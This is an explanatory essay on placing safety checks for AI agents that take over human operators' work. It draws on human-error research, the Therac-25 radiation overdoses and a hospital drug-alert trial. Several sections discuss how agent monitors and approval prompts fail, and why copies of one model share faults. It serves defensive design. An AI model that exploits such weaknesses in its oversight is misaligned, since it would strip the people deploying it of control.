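# Where Safety Checks Belong When an AI Agent Replaces a Human Operator

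## What a human operator's pause does, and where a check can sit

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. It can delete files, change settings, send messages and spend money, and companies increasingly let agents do these things with the same access as their own staff. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that agents need new forms of failure detection because an agent that goes wrong has already acted, whereas somebody still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer.

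People who run systems by hand read the screen, hesitate, or ask a colleague, and they catch some of their errors during these pauses. Usually nobody designed the pauses as a safety measure, so they appear in no specification and are easy to lose when an agent takes over. Whoever deploys the agent then has to decide where to put the lost checks, which depends on what the pauses did.

### One deletion, done twice

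Suppose a company wants to delete an old test server. An administrator opens the cloud provider's web page, scrolls down a list of forty machines and clicks on one called billing-test-2. A page loads with the server's details and a graph of its recent traffic. The administrator clicks "delete" and has to type the server's name to confirm. The job takes about two minutes.

An agent receives the same request as text and carries it out through tool calls. A tool call is one action the agent requests, such as running a command or sending a request to a service. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. Here, one call lists the servers and another deletes a server by its identifier. The agent can delete a server within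 seconds of listing it and go straight on to the next.

The administrator's two minutes could have helped in four ways. The administrator could have noticed a wrong target, such as billing-prod-2 being the highlighted row. They could have reconsidered deleting the server, because the traffic graph was not flat and the server was perhaps still in use. They could have asked someone. The two minutes also limited the speed of the work, so an administrator who was completely wrong about which servers were old would have deleted only a handful before somebody complained.

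A human operator's pause limits speed just by taking time, but its other benefits depend on what the person does during it. A model left idle for two minutes between tool calls computes nothing. A delay alone therefore slows the damage and gives people time to step in, but it doesn't make the model more likely to notice a wrong name. Making that more likely requires an added check, such as a call that fetches the server's recent traffic before any deletion.

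Some of the pause also comes after the action. Hospitals have measured this fairly well for doctors who order a drug for the wrong patient, which is much the same error as an administrator deleting the wrong server. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed fifteen American studies. The most common method searches the records for a clinician who places an order, withdraws it within ten minutes, and enters it for a different patient within another ten. About 76 percent of the matches are real wrong-patient orders, which the clinician caught shortly after placing them. In one of the studies, the median time between placing a drug order and cancelling it was about 23 minutes. Physicians in another said they usually noticed the error when they looked over an order they had already signed. Noticing it then only helps if the drug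 has not yet reached the patient. A deletion that takes effect immediately leaves no time to catch the error, whether a human or an agent requests it.

The same review shows that colleagues can catch errors but also interrupt the person entering orders. In one study, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the erroneous drug orders. But another study attributed more than 80 percent of wrong-patient orders to interruptions, and clinicians complained that nurses and other doctors kept asking them questions while they were entering orders.

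### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists classify human errors by where they arise between intention and result. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) analyzed about 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. Some slips are captures by habit, as when someone who means to stop at the fish shop drives the usual route home without stopping. Others come from an intention that is too loosely specified, as when someone puts the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening. A mode error is an action that would have been right if the system had been in a different state. In Norman's example, a user of an experimental text editor tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode, which destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing it.

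A lapse is a failure of memory in which the person leaves out a step. A mistake is an error in the plan, where the person does what they meant to do but it was the wrong thing. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who does not know to reduce a dose for a patient with kidney disease, and so does not reduce it, has made a mistake.

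*Human Factors in Requirements Engineering* (Viller, Bowers and Rodden, 1997) matches these errors to three levels of behaviour described by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety. Skill-based behaviour is routine work that needs little attention, and slips and lapses happen there. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar kind of problem and applies a stored solution, so errors come from a bad rule or from a good rule applied in the wrong situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from general knowledge when no rule fits. For the server, clicking the wrong row is a slip and forgetting the backup is a lapse. "No traffic for thirty days means that nobody uses it" is a reasonable rule, but it leads to a mistake when the server runs the accounts once a quarter.

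The division between slips and mistakes matters for checks because people detect the two differently. Norman argues that to catch a slip, some monitoring mechanism must compare what the person expected with what happened and find a discrepancy. A slip produces a discrepancy because the act does not match the intention, but in a mistake the act matches the plan, so the person has nothing to notice until the results come in. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews the evidence and reports that operators detect errors of execution fairly easily, while errors of diagnosis often need an outsider because the people involved have fixed on their own picture of the situation. Omissions are an exception among the errors of routine work, since people fail to notice many of their own.

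So taking time to reread a server's name helps prevent slips, while asking someone is the better defence against mistakes. These categories describe human errors, and a model's errors may not divide the same way. But an agent can fail in visibly similar ways, such as putting the wrong identifier into a call, skipping the backup, or exactly following a plan that rests on a false assumption. A check that is good at stopping one of these failures may do nothing about the others.

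### How well people catch their own errors

SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, gives averages for each of Rasmussen's levels.

| Level of behaviour | Share of all errors | Errors the person detects | Errors detected and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% | about 70% |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% | about 25% |

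These averages are rough because the ranges behind them are wide (50 to 90 percent for detection at the rule-based level). Weighting the last column by the shares of error suggests that people correct about 60 percent of their own errors. At the rule-based level, the fall from the top row to the bottom occurs because the immediate feedback shows that the person got what they asked for, as when the administrator asked for the server to disappear and it did.

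Finding errors in finished work is harder than most people expect. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people are 95 to 99 percent accurate when they calculate, write or enter spreadsheet cells. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets for errors found 60 percent of them on average. The rate varied widely by error. Among 14 errors of differing complexity, inspectors found three less than 10 percent of the time and half of the 14 less than 40 percent of the time.

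Formal double-checks do not solve the problem. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of drug administration for hospital staff, 60 percent of participants noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the name in the electronic record. The median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double-check procedure.

More time does help. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1983 edition has tables in which a control-room crew is less likely to fail to diagnose an abnormal event when it has more minutes to do so. Those tables rest largely on expert judgement, and they describe a crew answering an alarm, not someone about to click "delete" with no alarm sounding. They support the modest conclusion that people who have to work out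 what is going on do badly at first and better later.

The pause is therefore an unreliable check. It misses a large share of slips and most of the mistakes that come from misunderstanding the situation, and it gets worse with interruptions and hurry. Giving an agent the old human routine, including the delay, would reproduce a safeguard that was never very good. Knowing what the pause caught is still useful, because an agent deployed without a replacement check loses even that protection.

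### Forcing functions

Some checks do not depend on anyone's attention. Blavier and colleagues, following Reason, describe a forcing function as something that prevents a person from continuing until they have corrected the error. For example, the wrong key does not open a door, however tired the person is. An interlock is an engineered forcing function that makes a dangerous action physically or logically impossible unless set conditions hold.

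The box that asked the administrator to type the server's name is a weak forcing function. It makes the administrator look at the name again, which is a sensible defence against clicking the wrong row. There is some evidence that such steps work on people. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who had to re-enter a patient's identity reported that doing so made them notice a wrong selection before the system raised any alert. The box offers no protection when the administrator correctly types the name of a server that should have been kept.

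Typing a server's name to confirm its deletion does even less when the operator is an agent. The software already has the name from the earlier listing, and the model can copy it into the confirmation field without checking it against the original request. A confirmation step that works by making a human slow down therefore does not work on an agent, but a check on the state of the world applies equally to both. For example, the provider's system can refuse to delete any server that has handled traffic in the past thirty days.

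*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) already recommended placing checks on the effects of actions, except where operators must follow a specific sequence, because a check on effects makes no assumption about how the operator produces them. An agent may be able to delete the same server through a command, a script it has just written, or a direct request to the provider. A check on the deletion itself covers all three routes, including the two that a check on the command alone would miss.

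### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers regarded operators as unreliable and tried to automate their jobs. They automated the parts they could specify, leaving operators to do the rest and monitor the machine.

Even highly motivated observers cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also decay without use, so the person who has to take over from a failed controller may be out of practice just when the job calls for more skill than usual.

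The irony most relevant to agents is about speed. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. Operators can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. If they must follow the details, designers have to restore the pause by making the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way.

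The usual check on an agent is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. This returns the decision to a human but also brings back the monitoring problem, because people who see many prompts for mostly harmless actions tend to approve them without reading them closely.

Bainbridge also noticed that operators in manual control often see the results of an action within seconds and correct their own errors, while people who set up automatic equipment make the same types of error without getting adequate feedback. Someone who types a request to an agent and turns to other work is in the same position as the people setting up equipment. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that Bainbridge's ironies persisted despite faster and more reliable technology. It added some from cloud computing, where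 cheap resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures.

According to Bainbridge, a manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

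### How speed and numbers multiply an error

A short calculation shows how far an agent moves a task from the first of these situations towards the second:

**expected harmful actions before a halt = error probability × actions per minute per agent × number of agents × minutes to detection**

The error probability is the chance that any one action is harmful, and the minutes to detection are counted from the start of the work until somebody or something stops it. With an error probability of 0.001 and ten minutes to detection, one person taking 2 actions a minute causes an average of 0.001 × 2 × 1 × 10 = 0.02 harmful actions, or one in every fifty ten-minute periods. Fifty agents each taking 20 actions a minute cause an average of 0.001 × 20 × 50 × 10 = 10 harmful actions in one such period.

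Each agent here is as careful as the person, but the expected harm is 500 times as large because the work is done ten times as fast in fifty places at once. An error probability of about 0.001 is close to what careful professionals achieve. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites studies in which practitioners placed more than 99.9 percent of orders for the correct patient, and an estimate that the rest would amount to roughly 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States.

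Bringing the fifty agents down to the person's 0.02 through better behaviour alone would require cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to two in a million. A check placed in front of the actions would, on its own, need a miss rate (the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions it lets through) of 0.2 percent. Faster detection alone would have to stop everything within 1.2 seconds, which is too fast for a human watcher and leaves only something like a circuit breaker, a mechanism outside the controller that halts activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Improvements in several factors multiply, so moderate ones can achieve the same reduction, provided they do not all fail together.

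The formula counts actions without weighting them by how bad each one is. If a single deletion destroys the only copy of a company's records, detecting it quickly helps very little.

It also gives an average, which can mislead when the agents are copies of one model. Copies run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, and they usually receive the same instructions and tools. They do not act identically, because the software normally picks each word with some randomness, but whatever in a request leads one copy to the wrong server is likely to lead the others there too. Reason describes a similar problem in people, whom certain situations, called error traps, keep leading into the same kind of error, though fifty people at least differ in training, memory and mood.

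Suppose fifty agents each receive the same ambiguous request, and each has a 0.001 chance of misreading it. The expected number of errors is 0.05 whether or not the errors are linked. If the agents err independently, two or more misread the request in about 0.12 percent of cases, and all fifty practically never do. If the fault is wholly shared, all fifty delete the wrong thing at once in 0.1 percent of cases. Real copies fall somewhere in between. A second copy of the model is a poor reviewer of the first for the same reason. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once.

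### Six places for a check

An action passes through several hands between the model and the server, and a check can sit at any of these points:

- Training. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model proposes fewer harmful actions to begin with. The effect goes wherever the model goes, but only the developer, or someone else able to retrain the model, can produce it, and what it produces is a tendency.
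- Written instructions. The company that uses the agent adds a rule, such as "ask before deleting anything in production", to the text that the model receives with each task. This is the cheapest check to write. It also leaves the model that may have misjudged the server to judge whether the rule applies to it.
- A permission checker. This is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person, and it comes nearest to the colleague at the next desk. It can consider whether the aim makes sense, which fixed rules rarely can. Besides its miss rate it has a false-block rate, the share of permitted actions that it wrongly stops, and people tend to switch off a check that stops too much.
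- The tool or interface. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed request, even one the organisation's rules forbid. The company can instead put a gate in front of it: fixed code that allows or rejects an action by rule, with no AI model involved. What the tool displays matters too. In the study of patient photographs, which covered more than 2.5 million orders, showing the patient's picture at the top of the record went with a significant reduction in wrong-patient orders and cost the clinicians no extra time. A server list that puts "production, last request four seconds ago" beside each name might do something comparable for an agent, though a model can still disregard it.
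- Credentials. These are the keys that the agent's software presents to the cloud provider. If the key works only for test servers, a call that names a production server returns an error message and nothing else happens. Ideally the key would match the authorization scope, the set of objects and actions that a request permits the agent to touch. In practice companies often issue one broad key for many tasks, and a request to delete one server then runs with the power to delete all of them.
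- Undo in the system acted on. With a soft delete, the deletion takes effect only after a waiting period in which someone can reverse it. That restores the interval in which clinicians cancel their own orders, and it works even when neither the agent nor any checker had reason to think the action wrong at the time.

Undo is the only one of the six that deals with an error after it has happened. Reason had argued for this approach in *The detection of errors*, a chapter of the 1990 book *Human Error*. Since nobody can guarantee to eliminate errors, he said, people who run unforgiving technologies need better ways to limit the consequences.

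None of the six does everything a human operator's pause does. A gate or a narrow credential is good at stopping actions on the wrong target, if someone can list the wrong targets in advance. Reconsidering the aim takes judgement, so only the model, a permission checker or a person can do it. A speed limit needs no judgement and can sit in the tool or in the provider's system.

How much of this is worth building depends on the job. Partnership on AI says monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Its framework asks for stronger controls as the stakes rise, as actions become harder to reverse, and as the agent gains freedom to choose and chain its own tools. The framework lists deleting data as irreversible, but that depends on the system that holds the data. The same tool call can be undone on a server that keeps deleted files for a month, but not on one that erases them immediately.

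## Therac-25: a radiation machine that lost its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought to market in late 1982. AECL installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died as a result. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this kind of accident. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the control software instead.

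Leveson and Turner (1993) based *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* on lawsuits, government files and letters. They could learn little about how AECL had managed the software's development, and nothing about the background of the one programmer who wrote it.

### One beam for two treatments

A medical accelerator produces a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons treat the patient directly, and magnets sweep the beam over an area large enough to be safe. For deeper tumours, the beam strikes a target and produces X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens them out. The filter absorbs so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the electron current used in electron mode.

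The Therac-25 carried the equipment for both modes on a rotating turntable. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The basic danger was that the beam could fire at X-ray strength with no target or filter in front of it.

AECL had built the previous model, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. It was an older machine with a computer added for convenience, and it could run without it. It kept its mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits that monitored how the electron beam swept. On the Therac-25, software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

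In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained when questioned that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

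### Two accidents in Tyler, Texas

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center was preparing a man for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. (A rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Most treatments used X-rays, so this was what Norman calls a capture error, in which a habit takes over from the intended action. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values.

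Operators set some values by hand in the treatment room, and the computer compared these with what they typed at the console. When operators complained that typing everything again took too long, AECL let them copy the treatment-room values with the return key, so the comparison could catch few errors.

In Leveson and Turner's account, the screen showed "beam ready", and the operator pressed B to turn on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", the less serious of its two kinds of stop. A sheet on the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested, so she pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again.

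The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later.

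AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another man, saw Malfunction 54 again and heard him moaning for help. He died three weeks after the treatment.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, stopped using the machine and went through the keystrokes with the operator, who remembered them exactly. They found that the overdose happened only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will, and AECL's engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

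### What happened in eight seconds

The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. It worked as follows:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program took this to mean that the prescription was complete.
2. One task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
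3. The operator went back and changed the mode to electrons. The program was supposed to look for edits while it waited for the magnets, but it cleared the flag that enabled this test during the first of several waits. It missed any edit after that.
4. A different task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The operator returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The screen now showed electron mode, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. No part of the program compared the settings with the turntable's position, so the B key turned on the beam.

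The beam was intense enough to saturate the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. The operator's only instrument therefore made it look as if the patient needed more radiation.

The operator had caught and corrected a slip before it took effect, as a careful operator should. Her correction set off the fault because practice had made her fast. A beginner who took ten seconds to make it would not have triggered the fault. Years of trouble-free operation by people are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe for an agent, which may use it at speeds and in sequences that nobody has tried. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He concluded that designers have to prevent such failures from having catastrophic results.

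### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, heard about the Tyler accidents and tried to reproduce the problem on his own machine, at first without success. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then there was no trouble for months. New students made many mistakes and edited them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses and traced them to the bug.

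Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's protective circuits physically prevented the beam from turning on. This is close to a natural experiment on where to put a safety check. People triggered the same fault on both machines, and it blew fuses in one hospital's Therac-20 but killed two patients at another hospital that used the Therac-25. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in beam energy and design, and nobody counted how often operators triggered the fault on either. Still, the circuits directly explain the difference in outcomes.

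The Therac-20's interlock also hid the bug. Fuses had been blowing ever since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, but they looked like a nuisance until Borger investigated. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines to handle electron mode in the Therac-25. The older machine's clean record was evidence for its interlocks much more than for its software. An organisation that relies on an interlock needs to record every trip and find its cause, or it may carry the fault into a system without one.

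### Six overdoses and a counter

The doses below are estimates. The same fault delivered very different amounts when clinics simulated it on different machines.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; the overdose would have required a hip replacement |
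| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in the 1987 accident | Survived with minor disability after surgery |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April, already terminally ill |

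After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This blocked the known way of triggering the mismatch, but the mismatch arose in a different way in the second Yakima accident.

The Yakima operator had turned the turntable to the light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. While the machine prepared itself, a routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. The program checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

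The operator gave the command at exactly that moment. The full beam came on with the mirror in its path and no target. The prescription for the whole session was 86 rads, but the console showed no dose. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed P to proceed.

AECL repaired the error by setting Class3 to a fixed number instead of incrementing it. This coding error was unrelated to the one at Tyler, but in both cases the turntable's position depended on software and no separate device checked it. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should treat software as a single component and never give it sole responsibility for safety. More checking code in the same program could still share its faults, a problem known as common-cause failure. A separate circuit is much less exposed to this problem.

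### How the P key became routine

Operators could press P to resume treatment up to five times before the machine required a full reset. In Hamilton, the console displayed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator followed standard procedure by pressing P again until the machine suspended the treatment. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to doses that were too low.

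An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The manual did not explain the error codes. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development work.

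It is hard to blame the operators for learning to press P whenever the machine paused, since the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. In Rasmussen's terms, pressing P when that rule did not apply was a rule-based error, and the console gave operators no way to recognise those cases. Approval prompts for an agent can teach people the same habit.

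Canada's radiation regulator had identified the problem before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985 it asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing the P key. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. If AECL had fully complied, the first Tyler patient might have been spared his second dose, though he would already have received the first.

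### The repairs

After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and in February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatments. Under AECL's final repair plan, issued that July, any dose-related interruption suspended the treatment, and the operator had to enter all the values again. AECL had wanted to keep the simple pause for some of these malfunctions, but the FDA refused. The plan also replaced the malfunction codes with readable messages.

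The larger change added checks outside the program. A separate sensor showed the turntable's position, and interlocks kept the beam off unless the right equipment was in place. A new hardware circuit also shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whereas the old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. This circuit breaker responded to the radiation itself, so it also protected against bugs that nobody had found. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident, but the company had not yet installed them when it happened nine months later.

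Some laboratories now face a similar design choice with AI agents. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that coats mirrors with thin films. The control software applies the same interlocks to the agent's calls as to the human operators' panels. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter that checks each call an agent makes to a trapped-ion apparatus, for example against a cap on radio-frequency power. Both sets of checks are outside the model, so a bad decision by the agent does not disable them. But the mirror machine's interlocks are part of its control software, as the Therac-25's were. Neither system's safety layer checks whether the agent's recipe or experiment makes sense.

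### Causes beyond the missing interlock

Leveson and Turner advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. They also object to accounts that blame only a software error, because fixing each bug in turn had not made the machine safe. The same objection applies to blaming only the missing interlock, since AECL received several warnings that should have led it to restore one.

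After the first accident, the physicist in Marietta phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers said this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch failure that it could not reproduce, and claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic and the Canadian regulator both asked for an independent check on the turntable, but AECL did not install one. When staff at Yakima reported a striped burn in January 1986, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff had believed AECL's safety claim, and at one point they x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The first Tyler accident happened less than a month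 after AECL's reply.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. A hardware interlock can also be badly specified, since someone still has to decide which conditions it will enforce.

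Hardware interlocks can also break. *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok*, a 2004 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a Polish accelerator that injured five patients in 2001. After a power cut, a fault in the dose monitoring system made the dose rate look low, and staff raised a limit on the current to compensate. A safety interlock should have revealed the monitoring fault, but one of its components had failed unnoticed. This accident required two faults, compared with one at Tyler, which is an argument for having the interlock and testing it regularly.

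A working instrument does not help if staff dismiss its readings. The IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* also covers a Spanish hospital where a technician repaired an accelerator incorrectly in December 1990. A meter on the control panel then showed the maximum energy whatever setting the staff selected, and they assumed it was stuck. They treated 27 patients in ten days, and 15 of them died from the overexposure.

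## A hospital trial of drug warnings that could not be clicked away

After the repairs to the Therac-25, operators could no longer press P to continue after a dose-related malfunction. In 2006 two Philadelphia hospitals made a similar change to their prescribing software for one pair of drugs. They tested the change in a randomized trial, which showed how much it affected what clinicians did and some of its drawbacks.

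The drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

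### The trial

In a trial published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010, Strom and colleagues randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians and the rest nurse practitioners, into two groups. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when someone in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, a window appeared with the message that the order could not go through because of a significant interaction. To get past it, the clinician had to enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or else phone the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could bypass it, but doing so was deliberately inconvenient.

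In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about the combination, as was the hospitals' usual practice. The trial therefore compared the stop with a phone call, not with a pop-up that prescribers could dismiss.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 percent).

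This measure counted any doctor who did not reorder within ten minutes as a success, whether the doctor chose a safer antibiotic or was interrupted on the way to the phone. The 57.2 percent therefore probably includes some of the cases that ended the trial.

### Four delayed treatments

Four patients in the intervention group did not get a drug they needed on time, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Strom thought the prescribers had probably got distracted partway through the order and never called the pharmacist. In Reason's terms this is a lapse, and the stop made it possible by adding a step that someone had to remember.

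None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. But the university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, and AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that the hospitals abandoned the stop. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers watched for harm.

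It isn't clear that the stop did more harm than good. At the control group's rate, clinicians in the intervention group would have dropped about 26 of their 194 orders, but they dropped 111. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 extra orders and caused four known delays. If all 85 orders were dangerous, the stop did more good than harm unless an average delay was more than about 21 times as harmful as an average dangerous order. If half were legitimate, that threshold falls to about 11 times. Settling the question would require comparing bleeding in the two groups, and 342 alerts are far too few for that. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in an accompanying editorial that patients who needed the antibiotic faced more risk from going without it than from the combination, because it is the best drug for some serious infections.

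### What clinicians do with ordinary warnings

Most prescribing software only warns clinicians, who dismiss most of the warnings, much as programmers approve most of the prompts they get from coding agents. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) cites a review that found clinicians ignore or override between 49 and 96 percent of interaction alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and found that prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them even though all were for "very severe" interactions. A single combination of two types of anticoagulant produced almost half of the alerts.

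Warnings still do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. These included 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, which suggests that the overall count somewhat overstates how often alerts help.

Clinicians can have a high override rate without being careless. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary-care providers overrode 60 percent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If that sample is typical, a hard stop on every alert would have blocked about two appropriate orders for each inappropriate one.

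*Pharmacogenomics* alerts warn that a patient's genes affect how they process a drug. Clinicians' responses to these alerts depend heavily on what they already know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60 percent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4 percent when the patient had not. Emergency staff overrode 4 percent and rheumatologists 57 percent. A clinician who knows that a patient has tolerated a drug for years has evidence that the alert does not use, although past tolerance does not guarantee future safety.

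In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians override alerts because they have too much to process or because they become desensitized to familiar ones. Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient, but they did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that overload is the cause and that removing repeats could help.

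Recent work is more cautious about the term "alert fatigue". Ray and Wilson (2026) reviewed earlier reviews and concluded that the criteria for when it is present are poorly defined. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (October 2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of inattention, since it may reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

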